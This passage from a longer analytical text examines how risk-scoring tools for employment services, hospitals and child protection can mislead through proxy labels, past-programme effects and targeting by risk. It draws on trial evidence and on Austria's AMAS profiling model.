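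This is the most extreme form of the lock-in effect, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose groups C and D have the same prospects. Without a course, 50% of each group would fail the seven-month test and 40% would fail a similar test over two years. Half of C takes and completes the six-month course. All of these participants fail the seven-month test, but only 25% of them fail the two-year test.

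| | Group C (half take the course) | Group D (no course) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded risk, seven-month window | 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 75% | 50% |
| Recorded risk, two-year window | 40 − 0.5 × 15 = 32.5% | 40% |

C appears to be by far the more difficult group with the short window, but the easier group with the long one. The seven-month records are accurate, since the participants did not work for three of those months, but they are a bad guide to whether the course was worth taking. An agency that judged its courses by these records would cancel one that prevents 15 failures per hundred participants.

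If the label is long-term unemployment at 12 months, someone who starts a six-month course four months after registering still has two months to find a job before she reaches the limit. But the German legal definition counts time in a programme as unemployment, so anyone who completes a year of retraining is certain to become long-term unemployed. German records list programme participants as seeking work while not unemployed, and Bach and colleagues had to add these periods back to follow the legal definition. An analyst who took the code literally would end the spell on the first day of the course. Anyone who started a course within the first year would then be counted as having avoided long-term unemployment, whatever happened afterwards.

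With a longer window, analysts must wait longer for the outcome. Bach and colleagues had records up to the end of 2017 but could use only spells that began before that year. For spells that began in 2017, they could have seen which ones ended early but not yet which ones would last more than a year. An agency that wants recent data therefore has a reason to choose a short window, and short windows make long courses look worst.

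### Medical costs as a measure of illness

The best-documented case of a misleading proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals buy risk scores to decide who should get one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that one widely used tool predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how ill they were.

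The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the 2013–2015 scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th for enrolment. The researchers then compared the costs and health of Black and White patients with the same score.

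The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe illness in Black patients than in White patients with the same score.

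Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues explain the gap by citing other research on obstacles to care such as transport and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. People who receive less care cost less, so a model that predicts their costs accurately will understate how ill they are.

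To measure the consequences, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, this raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

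| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are reasonably accurate by ordinary measures, and a developer could defend any of them. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first model to the last. Doctors' discretion over enrolment raised the share of Black patients only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn names at random from patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled those with the worst predicted health.

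The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Chronic conditions are also a proxy, because they are recorded only after a doctor diagnoses them. If Black patients had less access to doctors, the true gap in health may be larger than the measured one. A better measure of illness also does not show who would gain most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues say that finding this out requires estimating the programme's effect on each patient, and that health systems instead assume the sickest patients benefit most.

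More recently, researchers have tried to detect such problems before a developer chooses a label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares how readily a model can learn from the records of different groups. Among high-risk patients, the gap between Black and White patients was 0.47 on the paper's scale when the label was total cost, and statistically indistinguishable from zero when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, significant gaps remained whichever label the researchers used, so a check limited to high-risk patients can miss them.

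An employment service would repeat the hospitals' mistake if it measured need by what it had spent on similar clients. Those who had found it hardest to get on a course would look the least needy, because the service had spent little on people like them.

### When the agency's own decision is the label

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied an American tool that helps child protection staff choose which reports to investigate. It scores each reported child from 1 to 20 on the risk that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. The developers wanted to predict serious maltreatment, but many incidents never reach the agency. They chose placement instead because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in the agency's files, although staff have some discretion over it.

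A child is placed outside the home only if the agency investigates the family. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, staff investigate about 30% of reports. If a child suffers harm at home and nobody investigates, the child has no recorded placement and looks safe in the data. A child in equal danger is more likely to be removed, and so to have a bad outcome recorded, if the agency watches the family closely. Without the tool, staff investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers accounted for underlying risk factors. If the same was true when the training data were collected, some of the racial difference in scores could reflect which families the agency investigated.

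Removing a child also makes it impossible to observe what would have happened at home. Raji and colleagues describe the same problem in courts, where nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have missed his trial if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Grimon and Mills judged the tool by hospital records of harm rather than by placements. In their randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, staff could consult the score for some families but not for others. Children's admissions for injuries were 21% lower when staff had access to the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The trial is good evidence for showing staff the score but weaker evidence for ranking children by it, because staff did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the tool let staff concentrate on other information, and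 their simulations suggest that staff with the tool did better than the score would have done alone.

The harm a poor label can do also depends on the decision it informs. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares two tools in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that both predict foster care placement. One helps staff screen reports of maltreatment, where a mistaken high score can contribute to separating a family unjustly. The other, Hello Baby, directs early support to families with young children, where the same mistake would mainly lead to a family being offered help it does not need.

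Employment services also create labels through their own decisions. If an office removes a jobseeker from the register for missing an appointment, her file shows her unemployment ending that day, and a 12-month label may then record a success.

### Why extra inputs can make a score worse

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that giving a model every available input is sound practice for predicting the recorded outcome, but can worsen predictions of what that outcome is meant to measure. Developers often include every input because they expect the model to ignore the useless ones.

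Their main example is a court that uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Two men have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where an offence is more likely to lead to an arrest. He has probably committed fewer offences than the other man. If neighbourhood has little influence on crime, he is also less likely to offend again, but he may be more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input raises his score when it should lower it.

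The same thing can happen with a jobseeker's local office. Suppose a lenient office keeps people on the register until they find work, while a strict one strikes many of them off. Two clients, one from each office, have each spent 12 months on the register in the past. The strict office's client has probably been out of work longer than her record shows, so her prospects are worse. Say people like her have a 60% risk of being out of work in a year's time, compared with 50% for the lenient office's client. But a third of the strict office's clients who are still out of work will have left the register by then, so their recorded risk is only 40%.

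| | Lenient office | Strict office | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk of being out of work | 50% | 60% | |
| Score without the office as an input | 45% | 45% | 125 |
| Score with the office as an input | 50% | 40% | 200 |

The last column measures how far the scores are from the true risks, in squared percentage points, assuming the offices have equal numbers of clients. Adding the office makes the model predict registration exactly, but it also makes the model worse at identifying who will be out of work and ranks the two clients in the wrong order.

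The general result is a short formula. Let N be need, X the inputs the model already has, Z the extra input, and S the score with Z included. Adding Z changes the average squared error, measured against need, by the average of

Var(S | X) − 2 × Cov(S, N | X).

The variance measures how far Z spreads out the scores of people who are otherwise alike, and it is never negative. The covariance measures whether those differences in score follow differences in need. If scores tend to rise as need falls, adding Z must increase the error. In the example, the variance is 25 and the covariance is −25, so the error rises by 25 + 2 × 25 = 75. Even when the scores move in the right direction, the error rises if the covariance is less than half the variance, because the scores then move too far.

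Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule for a single input with a linear effect. Developers should leave the input out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is positively related to the label and negatively related to need, or the reverse. They can calculate its relation to the label from their data, but they usually have to assume its relation to need. In a simulation based on 25,918 felony cases, including the neighbourhood made the risk scores better or worse depending on how the researchers assumed it was related to crime. More information helps if the label differs from need only by random noise that is unrelated to any of the inputs.

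The researchers also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues. They trained two models to predict medical costs. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the 128-input model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. Dropping inputs can therefore reduce the damage when an agency has no better label.

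### When both errors occur

Risk scores can be wrong because a programme changed past clients' outcomes (treatment error) or because the label mismeasures those outcomes (label error). Zhang and Coston point out that, under suitable conditions, treatment error can be remedied by training the model only on people who received the decision of interest, such as no programme. This does not correct label error, so a model trained this way on a poor label will give good estimates of the wrong outcome.

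Suppose 60% of a group would be out of work after a year without help, but a quarter of those people would have left the register by then. Half of the group takes a course that lowers their risk of being out of work to 40% and keeps those still out of work in touch with the agency.

| Risk after one year | No programme | Past practice (half took the course) |
|---|---|---|
| Still on the register | 45% | 42.5% |
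| Out of work | 60% | 50% |

An ordinary profiling model predicts a risk of 42.5%. Correcting only the treatment error gives 45%, and correcting only the label error gives 50%. The agency needs both corrections to get 60%. Because of the label error, the course also appears to lower risk from 45% to 40%, when it really lowers it from 60% to 40%. If two-fifths of the untreated people who were out of work had left the register, the recorded risk for untreated people would be 36%, below the 40% for treated people, and the course would look harmful.

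The errors can also cancel out. Suppose a group has the same 60% untreated risk, but a third of untreated people who are out of work leave the register, so the recorded risk for untreated people is 40%. If half the group took a harmful course that raised their risk to 80% and kept them all registered, the whole group's recorded risk would be 60%, the same as its untreated risk. Removing the participants from the data, which is the remedy for treatment error, would then lower the estimate to 40% and make it less accurate.

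In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this interaction in the medical cost data. Among patients without high medical need, 37% of those outside the care programme had high costs, compared with 64% of those enrolled, probably because closer supervision leads to more spending. Among patients with high need, 39% of those outside the programme did not have high costs, compared with 13% of those enrolled. Because cost measured need differently in the two groups and few patients were enrolled, a single correction based on all patients would be about right for those outside the programme but far off for those in it.

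The method corrects for both errors by using separate error rates for people with and without the programme. In experiments with partly simulated data from health care and employment trials, models that corrected for only one error had serious shortcomings. But the basic version assumes that error rates are the same for everyone within each group, and the racial gap in medical costs shows how this assumption can fail.

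The agency also has to know the error rates, or make assumptions that let it estimate them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample when collecting it for everybody would cost too much. An employment service could phone some of the people who left its register and ask whether they had found a job. It would need to sample programme participants and non-participants separately, since the label may be wrong more often for one group.

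## Whether people at high risk gain most: evidence from trials

If an agency corrected its records for past programmes and found a good measure of need, so that it knew every jobseeker's untreated risk exactly, it could rank its clients by need. Whether those at the top would also gain most from a programme depends on how programme effects vary with untreated risk.

Take a group with an untreated risk of r. If a programme rescues a share h of those who would have become long-term unemployed, and holds back a share k of those who would have found work, it lowers the group's risk by

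r × h − (1 − r) × k.

The formula gives a reason to expect high-risk people to gain most, because as r rises, more people could benefit and fewer could lose. If h is 30% and k is 10% at every level of risk, a course lowers risk by 22 percentage points among people whose untreated risk is 80%. It raises risk by 2 points among people whose untreated risk is 20%, because most would have found work without it and some lose time on the course.

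But h may not stay the same as risk rises. Someone at 80% risk may have poor health, no qualifications and few vacancies nearby, and a course removes at most one of these obstacles. Liu and colleagues suggest that the support programmes courts offer to defendants awaiting trial might likewise help people on the margin without overcoming the larger problems that others face. If h falls quickly enough as risk rises, the effect can stay flat, fall or peak at a medium level of risk.

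Suppose an agency has 100 programme places for 400 clients, with 100 clients at each of four levels of untreated risk. The table shows four patterns of how much the programme might reduce each group's risk, in percentage points. For each pattern, it also shows how many cases of long-term unemployment the agency would prevent if it filled the places by risk, by lottery or by size of effect.

| Pattern | 20% risk | 40% risk | 60% risk | 80% risk | Prevented by risk ranking | By lottery | By effect ranking |
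|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Flat | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Falling | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Highest in the middle | 8.9 | 15 | 17.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.6 | 17.1 |

If a programme's effect rises with risk, ranking people by risk gives the best results. If the effect is the same at every level of risk, the order makes no difference to the results, so the agency could put the neediest first without worsening them. If the effect falls with risk, ranking by risk is much worse than a lottery, and if it peaks at medium risk, ranking by risk is about as good as a lottery.

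The table also assumes that people with the same risk gain equally. But one jobseeker may have a 60% risk because her computer skills are out of date and another because he is ill, and a computer course would help only the first. Liu and colleagues conclude that how much benefit is lost by ranking people by risk depends on how closely risk correlates with the programme's effect, and that agencies should investigate this correlation.

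### Why the same push can help most in the middle

The bottom row of the table comes from a common statistical assumption, which is that a programme has the same effect on everyone's log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 80% means odds of 80 to 20, or 4. The log-odds are the logarithm of that number. Subtracting a constant from everyone's log-odds is the same as dividing everyone's odds by a constant. Here is what happens if a programme halves them:

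| Untreated risk | Odds | Odds with programme | Risk with programme | Fall in risk (points) | Share rescued (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.026 | 2.6% | 2.4 | 49% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 11.1% | 8.9 | 44% |
| 40% | 0.667 | 0.333 | 25.0% | 15.0 | 38% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 42.9% | 17.1 | 29% |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 66.7% | 13.3 | 17% |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 90.5% | 4.5 | 5% |

At a risk of 5%, few people would have the bad outcome without the programme, so it cannot achieve much even though it prevents half of these cases. At 95%, nearly everyone would have the bad outcome, but the programme prevents only one case in twenty. The largest fall is at a risk of about 59%, which the programme lowers to 41%, equally far from 50%. For a programme with a small effect, the fall is roughly proportional to r × (1 − r), which is highest at 50%.

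Suppose people find work when their circumstances and luck together pass a threshold, and the programme adds the same amount to everyone's total. The programme then changes the outcome only for people who would otherwise have fallen just short, and most of them are in the middle of the risk range.

A real programme may not work like this. A logistic regression that gives a programme a single weight assumes that the programme's effect is constant in log-odds, so the predicted effects peak in the middle of the risk range even if the real effects do not. To find out whether the peak is real, an agency has to compare people who got the programme with similar people who did not, at each level of risk. A lottery is the safest way to create such groups.

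### Kentucky's lottery among tied claimants

Kentucky ran a lottery of this kind within its profiling system. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, studied benefit claims that began between October 1994 and June 1996. The state scored claimants from 1 to 20 by the share of their benefit entitlement they were likely to use. A score of 20 meant 95% to 100%, 19 meant 90% to 95%, and so on. (Van Landeghem and colleagues mistakenly describe a score of 20 as the top 5% of claimants.) The score was moderately accurate. Claimants the model selected would use 78% of their possible benefits, compared with 67% for claimants chosen at random and about 93% for a perfect selection.

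Places went to the claimants with the highest scores first, and in some weeks a local office ran out of places partway through a group with the same score. If ten people were tied and seven places remained, a lottery decided which seven had to take part. Lotteries in 286 groups, averaging seven people each, required 1,236 claimants to take part and exempted 745. This design, called a tie-breaking experiment, is easier to defend politically than an ordinary trial because nobody with a higher score loses a place to the lottery. But it directly measures effects only for people at the cut-off. Ties at the cut-off were also rare, because the economy was so strong that offices had room for 83% of all claimants.

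The programme began with a letter telling claimants that they had to attend job search services and might lose their benefit if they did not. Staff then assessed those who came to an orientation session. They referred 77% of them to inexpensive activities such as job search workshops, which usually took four to six hours, and only 14% to education or training.

On average, claimants who had to take part drew benefit for 2.2 fewer weeks, received $143 less and earned $1,054 more in the year after they filed their claim. The estimate of 2.2 weeks is probably too high, because $143 is less than one week of the average benefit ($168), and Black and colleagues found signs that the state's records left out some weeks from repeat claims. The programme still paid for itself, since it cost about $12 per participant, or $22 including start-up costs.

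Much of the effect came before any services began. About 13% of the treated group left benefit after the first two weeks, around the time of the letter, compared with 4% of the control group. The treated group's earnings were higher for two quarters and then no different from the control group's. Black and colleagues conclude that the requirement mainly led people who were ready for work to take a job sooner.

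If the score were a good guide to who gains most, the effects would be larger at higher scores. The next table shows the estimated effects for four score ranges.

| Score | Weeks on benefit | Benefit received | Share who used up their benefit | Earnings in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–13 | −2.2 | −$270 | −5.5 points | +$940 |
| 14–15 | −1.9 | −$14 | +3.0 points | −$1,257 |
| 16 | −3.1 | −$466 | −9.5 points | +$4,176 |
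| 17–19 | −1.9 | +$182 | +2.7 points | +$690 |

None of the columns shows a steady rise. Black and colleagues say the results give little support to the assumption behind the system, that people with the longest expected claims gain most from it.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate relationship. Given the standard errors, the reduction in weeks on benefit could have been 2.3 weeks larger in the highest range than in the lowest, or 3.1 weeks smaller. Earnings are the only outcome for which the four ranges differ significantly, and the difference comes from an isolated spike at a score of 16. This may well be chance, since it is hard to see why a programme would raise earnings by $4,176 at one score and lower them by $1,257 just below it.

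Within each tied group, the lottery makes a fair comparison. But the score at which programme places ran out depended largely on the office, with differences between offices accounting for 64% of its variation. Comparing high with low scores therefore also partly compares local job markets and staff.

An earlier working paper with the same title (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) ranked treated and untreated claimants separately by how long they had drawn benefit, then compared people at the same position in the two lists. The reduction in time on benefit ranged from 1.1 to 3.7 weeks. It was large for the middle half of claimants and very small for those who would otherwise have used up, or nearly used up, their benefit.

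The evidence for a peak in the middle is weaker than it seems. The method assumes that the programme shortens claims without changing anyone's place in the order. Benefit records also stop at 26 weeks, so they cannot show the gain of a claimant who finds a job after 30 weeks instead of 50. The programme may therefore have helped claimants at the top more than the records show.

### Reminders to students in New York

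A much larger experiment directly tested the two ways of ranking, though for a different kind of help. American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the design organisation ideas42 sent randomly chosen community college students a series of texts and emails urging them to renew before a June deadline. The others got only the college's usual emails. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2024; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2025), Athey, Keleher and Spiess analysed the results for more than 53,000 students.

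On average, the reminders raised the share of students who filed by the deadline. In 2017, the gain was 6.4 percentage points, from 37% to 43%, among 25,167 students, half of whom got the reminders. In 2018, it was 12.1 points, from 38% to 50%, among 40,638 students.

The researchers then asked which students a college should choose if it could remind only some of them. They used the 2017 data, which had the larger control group, and trained a model on the students who got no reminders to predict each student's chance of filing without one. This chance is equivalent to untreated risk, and the reminders could not distort it because a lottery had created the control group. The obvious policy is to start with the students least likely to file, who seem to need reminders most.

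The lottery also let Athey and colleagues estimate how any such policy would have performed. They used the students whose lottery result matched what the policy would have assigned them, whether that was reminders or no reminders. With suitable weights, these students' filing rate gives an estimate of the rate under the policy. The researchers always tested a policy on students whose data they had not used to build it. The table shows the results for policies that remind half of the students, alongside those for reminding nobody and everybody.

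| Who gets reminders | Share who file on time | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to file | about 38.5% | under a third |
| A random half | about 40% | 50% |
| The half with the largest effects, according to a causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, according to a log-odds model | about 41.7% | about 75% |
| Everybody | about 43.4% | 100% |

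Choosing the students who seemed to need help most was considerably worse than choosing at random. The opposite policy of starting with the students most likely to file did quite well. Athey and colleagues suggest that a weak prompt works best on students already close to filing, and that those unlikely to file are also hard to persuade. Students who had dropped out by the spring gained less from the reminders than those still enrolled.

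A causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches for groups of people in whom a treatment has different effects, without assuming any particular relationship between risk and effect. The log-odds model is much simpler. It takes each student's predicted chance of filing and assumes that the reminders add the same amount to everyone's log-odds. The resulting policy puts students with middling chances first and those with the lowest chances last. This order follows from the assumption, but the test of the policy did not rely on the assumption, so the good result is evidence that effects were larger in the middle than at the bottom.

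The simpler model did better because it is easier to predict who will file than whom a reminder will affect, and the model derived the second prediction from the first. The causal forest's estimates were noisy even with 25,000 students, and the actual differences in effect between students were only about three-quarters as large as it predicted. In the researchers' simulations, the causal forest did better than the simple model when effects varied much more between students, and worse when the sample was halved and effects varied little.

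Athey and colleagues note that targeting had limited practical value here, because reminders are cheap and showed no sign of putting anyone off filing. They also accept that a college might care more about the students with the lowest chances. A later section discusses such moral reasons for putting the worst-off first. But even a college with that aim would gain little by sending these students reminders that rarely work on them. It would do better to use the estimates to identify students whom reminders are unlikely to help, and design something else for them.

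### Five trials compared

One experiment with reminders cannot show how common this pattern is. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024, revised 2025) applied the same analysis to five randomised trials. One gave large grants to very poor households in India and measured their spending. Another offered American workers job training through the National Supported Work programme and measured their income in 1978. A third, in Tennessee, put kindergarten pupils in small classes and recorded their test scores. The other two tested a liquorice gargle for sore throats after surgery and acupuncture for chronic headaches.

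For each trial, the researchers used the control group to predict people's risk of a bad outcome without treatment, and estimated how the effect of treatment varied with that risk. The effect tended to rise with risk in most trials, but hardly varied with it for job training, the only programme of the five meant to raise earnings from work. The margins of error were wide in every trial, and there was hardly any statistically significant evidence that high-risk people gained more. Treating the highest-risk people first usually looked somewhat better than choosing at random, but the difference was within the margin of error in all five trials.

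Sharma and Wilder then tried to improve on ranking by risk by predicting treatment effects from people's characteristics. This was clearly better only in the Tennessee trial, which was by far the largest, with 3,712 pupils. In the job training trial, the estimates also favoured predicted effects, but the difference was within the margin of error. There was no clear difference in the other three trials. Sharma and Wilder conclude that most of these data sets were too small, or recorded too little about each person, to show who would benefit.

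A trial needs many more people to detect a difference in effects between groups than to detect an average effect of the same size. Suppose half of the people in a trial get a programme, and about half of those without it become long-term unemployed. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 10 percentage points at the usual significance level, the trial needs about 800 people. To have the same chance of detecting that the effect is 10 points larger in the high-risk half than in the low-risk half, it needs about 3,100. If the difference is only 5 points, it needs about 12,500. The job training data cover 722 people, fewer than any of these sample sizes.

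Agencies rarely have trial data. They usually have records of programmes where caseworkers decided who got what, so estimates of programme effects may be biased by unmeasured confounding. To imitate this bias, Sharma and Wilder deleted up to 40% of the trial data, removing the treated people who appeared to have gained most and the untreated people who appeared to have the least to gain. They then estimated effects from the remaining data and checked the resulting choices against the original trial. The bias made little difference where the original data contained little information about who benefits. In Tennessee, the advantage of choosing people by estimated effect rather than by risk shrank as the bias grew, and eventually disappeared.

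A further ranking, meant to show what better predictions could achieve, ordered people by an estimate of the treatment's effect on each of them. The estimate used the person's own outcome, which no agency could know in advance. With equal weight on everyone's gains, this ranking beat ranking by risk in every trial when there was no bias, and it did at least as well as ranking by risk under fairly severe bias.

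These comparisons count a gain as equally valuable whoever receives it. Sharma and Wilder also calculated how much more weight gains among high-risk people would need for ranking by risk to do better. The next table gives approximate results with 10% of the data removed. A ratio of 4.5 means ranking by risk does better once a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk counts 4.5 times as much as the same gain for someone at the 25th. A ratio of 1 means ranking by risk does at least as well even with equal weights, and "none" means no ratio below 100 was enough.

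| Trial | People | Ratio when effects are predicted from characteristics | Ratio when people's own outcomes are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to poor households | 796 | 1 | 70 |
| Job training | 722 | none | 26 |
| Liquorice gargle | 236 | 1 | 55 |
| Acupuncture | 401 | 4.5 | 43 |
| Small classes | 3,712 | 4.5 | none |

The two columns of ratios support very different conclusions. The last column overstates the case in suggesting that only an extreme preference for high-risk people could justify ranking by risk, because the researchers used the same outcomes to rank people by estimated gain and to judge that ranking. A trained worker who simply had a lucky year appears to have gained a lot from the training, so she ranks high, and her luck then counts as a success for the ranking. Some of the advantage of ranking by estimated gain would appear even if everyone gained equally.

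Results are mixed in the column for predictions from characteristics, which are closer to what an agency could make. For grants and the gargle, ranking by risk was at least as good as ranking by estimated effects with equal weights, whatever share of the data the researchers removed. The job training figures are erratic. Equal weights were enough with 25% or 30% of the data removed, but with most amounts no ratio of weights was enough. These results do not support the strong claim in the paper's abstract that ranking by risk is "almost always inferior" to ranking by even biased estimates of effects.

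### How far this applies to jobseekers

The New York reminders and the Kentucky letter both prompted people to do something they could already do. A student can renew an application in half an hour, and many of the claimants who left benefit after the letter were ready to work. This may explain why a prompt does little for people who face larger obstacles. A year of retraining or a wage subsidy is meant to remove such obstacles, so its effect could rise with risk even if the effect of a letter does not. The Kentucky trial cannot settle this because too few claimants went into training.

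Labour market programmes, unlike reminders, can also do harm through the lock-in effect. The harm is greatest for people who would have found a job quickly, and they have low untreated risk. In the formula at the start of this section, k is close to zero for a text message but may be substantial for a six-month course. Gains are therefore more likely to rise with risk for long courses than the New York results suggest, at least at the lower end of the risk range. The lock-in effect doesn't settle whether people at 90% risk gain more than people at 60%. Austria's plan to direct programmes by predicted job prospects, covered in the next section, assumed that they do not.

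The medical trials are the least informative about jobseekers. Patients with mild pain have little room to improve on a pain scale, so measured effects can rise with severity partly because of the scale. Jobseekers also compete for vacancies, whereas relieving one patient's pain does not make another's worse. In Kentucky, treated and untreated claimants looked for work in the same towns at the same time. The trial may therefore overstate the programme's benefit, because treated claimants may have taken jobs that untreated claimants would otherwise have got.

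Of the five trials, the job training trial is the closest to an employment service's work. Its estimated effects varied little with risk, which agrees with Kentucky's results. But both estimates are imprecise and come from American programmes of the 1970s and 1990s. Many agencies could run a larger test. Kentucky's system handled 57,779 claimants in 21 months, enough to compare effects across the whole range of risk if the lottery had included claimants at every score, not only those with tied scores.

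## Austria's plan to direct programmes by predicted job prospects

Austria's employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned to take costly programmes away from people with poor job prospects because it thought these people gained little from them. *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a set of AMS slides, shows unemployment rising from 5.9% in 2008 to 9.1% in 2015 and 2016. Money was short, and the AMS believed its programmes were achieving less than before. In 2015 it began to develop a new way of sorting clients. It commissioned the research company Synthesis Forschung to build a profiling model called the Labour Market Chances Assistance System (AMAS), which became known in the public debate as the AMS algorithm.

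### How AMAS scored a jobseeker

AMAS predicted the chance of finding work, so a low score was bad news. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, explain that it sorted earlier clients into small cells by thirteen characteristics:

- six personal ones: gender, age group, nationality, education, health restrictions and care duties
- five from the previous four years: type of occupation, days in work, number of unemployment spells, whether any spell lasted over six months, and participation in programmes
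- two about the current situation: the local labour market and the time already spent unemployed.

A client's predicted chance was the share of earlier clients in her cell who had found enough work. Suppose the cell of the 50-year-old warehouse clerk from the first section contains 200 earlier clients, 46 of whom found enough work, so her predicted chance is 23%. Some of those 46 may have found that work with the help of a programme.

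The categories allow roughly 100,000 combinations, before counting the twelve lengths of unemployment for which AMAS made separate calculations. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of registered jobseekers peaked at about 350,000 in 2017. Many combinations therefore had almost no jobseekers in them, and the developers merged these by dropping one characteristic after another. The developers also made separate calculations for young people, recent immigrants and others with gaps in their records.

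The AMS's published method document, *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), instead presented a logistic regression. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) reports a later clarification that the regression was only a simplified representation of the cells.

AMAS calculated two chances for each client, one short-term and one long-term, and used them to form three groups:

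| Group | Predicted chance | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least 66% for three months of unsubsidised work within the next seven | Limited help, such as job search training; no wage subsidies, created jobs or costly courses |
| Medium | Everyone else | The most intensive counselling and full access to programmes |
| Low | Below 25% for six months of unsubsidised work within the next 24 | Mainly a voluntary counselling service run by outside organisations |

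Some fixed rules overrode the scores. Anyone with a job offer went into the high group, and nobody under 25 could go into the low group. People in groups that federal guidelines targeted for a particular programme stayed eligible for it whatever their score. Caseworkers could overrule the model, which the AMS described as a second opinion.

The medium group was very broad, ranging from people with a 25% chance of six months' work in two years to people with a 65% chance of three months' work in seven months. At either edge, a difference of one percentage point could determine whether someone got a training place. Allhutter and colleagues found two explanations for the thresholds. The method document describes a statistical rule that balances the two kinds of error, while the AMS later said it had chosen the thresholds so that misclassified clients would tend to be placed in the medium group,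 where they would still get full support.

The developers reported that 81–91% of low-group predictions were correct, but a well-calibrated model would be right about at least 75% of this group, because everyone in it had a predicted chance below 25%.

### The employment service's case

The AMS argued that the same money would produce the most jobs if spent on people with middling prospects. It thought most people with good prospects would soon find work anyway, so an expensive course for them would be wasted. People with poor prospects were, in its view, too far from the labour market for training or a subsidised job to achieve much.

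In its notes on how to explain the plan to clients, the AMS also argues that the plan would free up caseworkers' time. Outside organisations would take over intensive counselling of people with poor prospects, so AMS staff could help the medium group and match people with vacancies, a service that would remain open to everyone. The outside counselling included individual and group sessions, workshops and help with health problems. The AMS hoped that it would lead to at least as many jobs as the old programmes, at a lower cost.

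This reasoning is plausible, and the New York reminders also worked much better on students with middling chances of filing than on those least likely to file. But the AMS had no comparable evidence for its own programmes. Most other countries with profiling used it to find people at high risk and help them early, so their experience didn't test the Austrian idea either. In its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), the labour ministry (BMASGK) promised that a research institute would observe the system's introduction and report on problems. By then the decision about who should lose access to programmes had already been taken, on the untested premise that people with poor prospects gain little from them.

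### Testing the premise

Eppel and colleagues, economists at the Austrian research institute WIFO, tested it with records from before the planned change. Caseworkers had assigned programmes without seeing any AMAS score, so the model could not have influenced who took part.

The researchers had no access to the AMS's own calculations, so they rebuilt the model with logistic regressions on nearly the same characteristics. To get groups of about the right size and composition, they had to move the thresholds to 55% and 30%. Their version put 13.3% of unemployed people in 2014–2017 in the high group, 58.8% in the medium group and 27.8% in the low group. Almost two-thirds of the low group were already long-term unemployed, and many were older, had health problems or had little education. Nearly three-quarters of training participants came from the medium group, so the AMS was already giving this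 group more than its share of training places.

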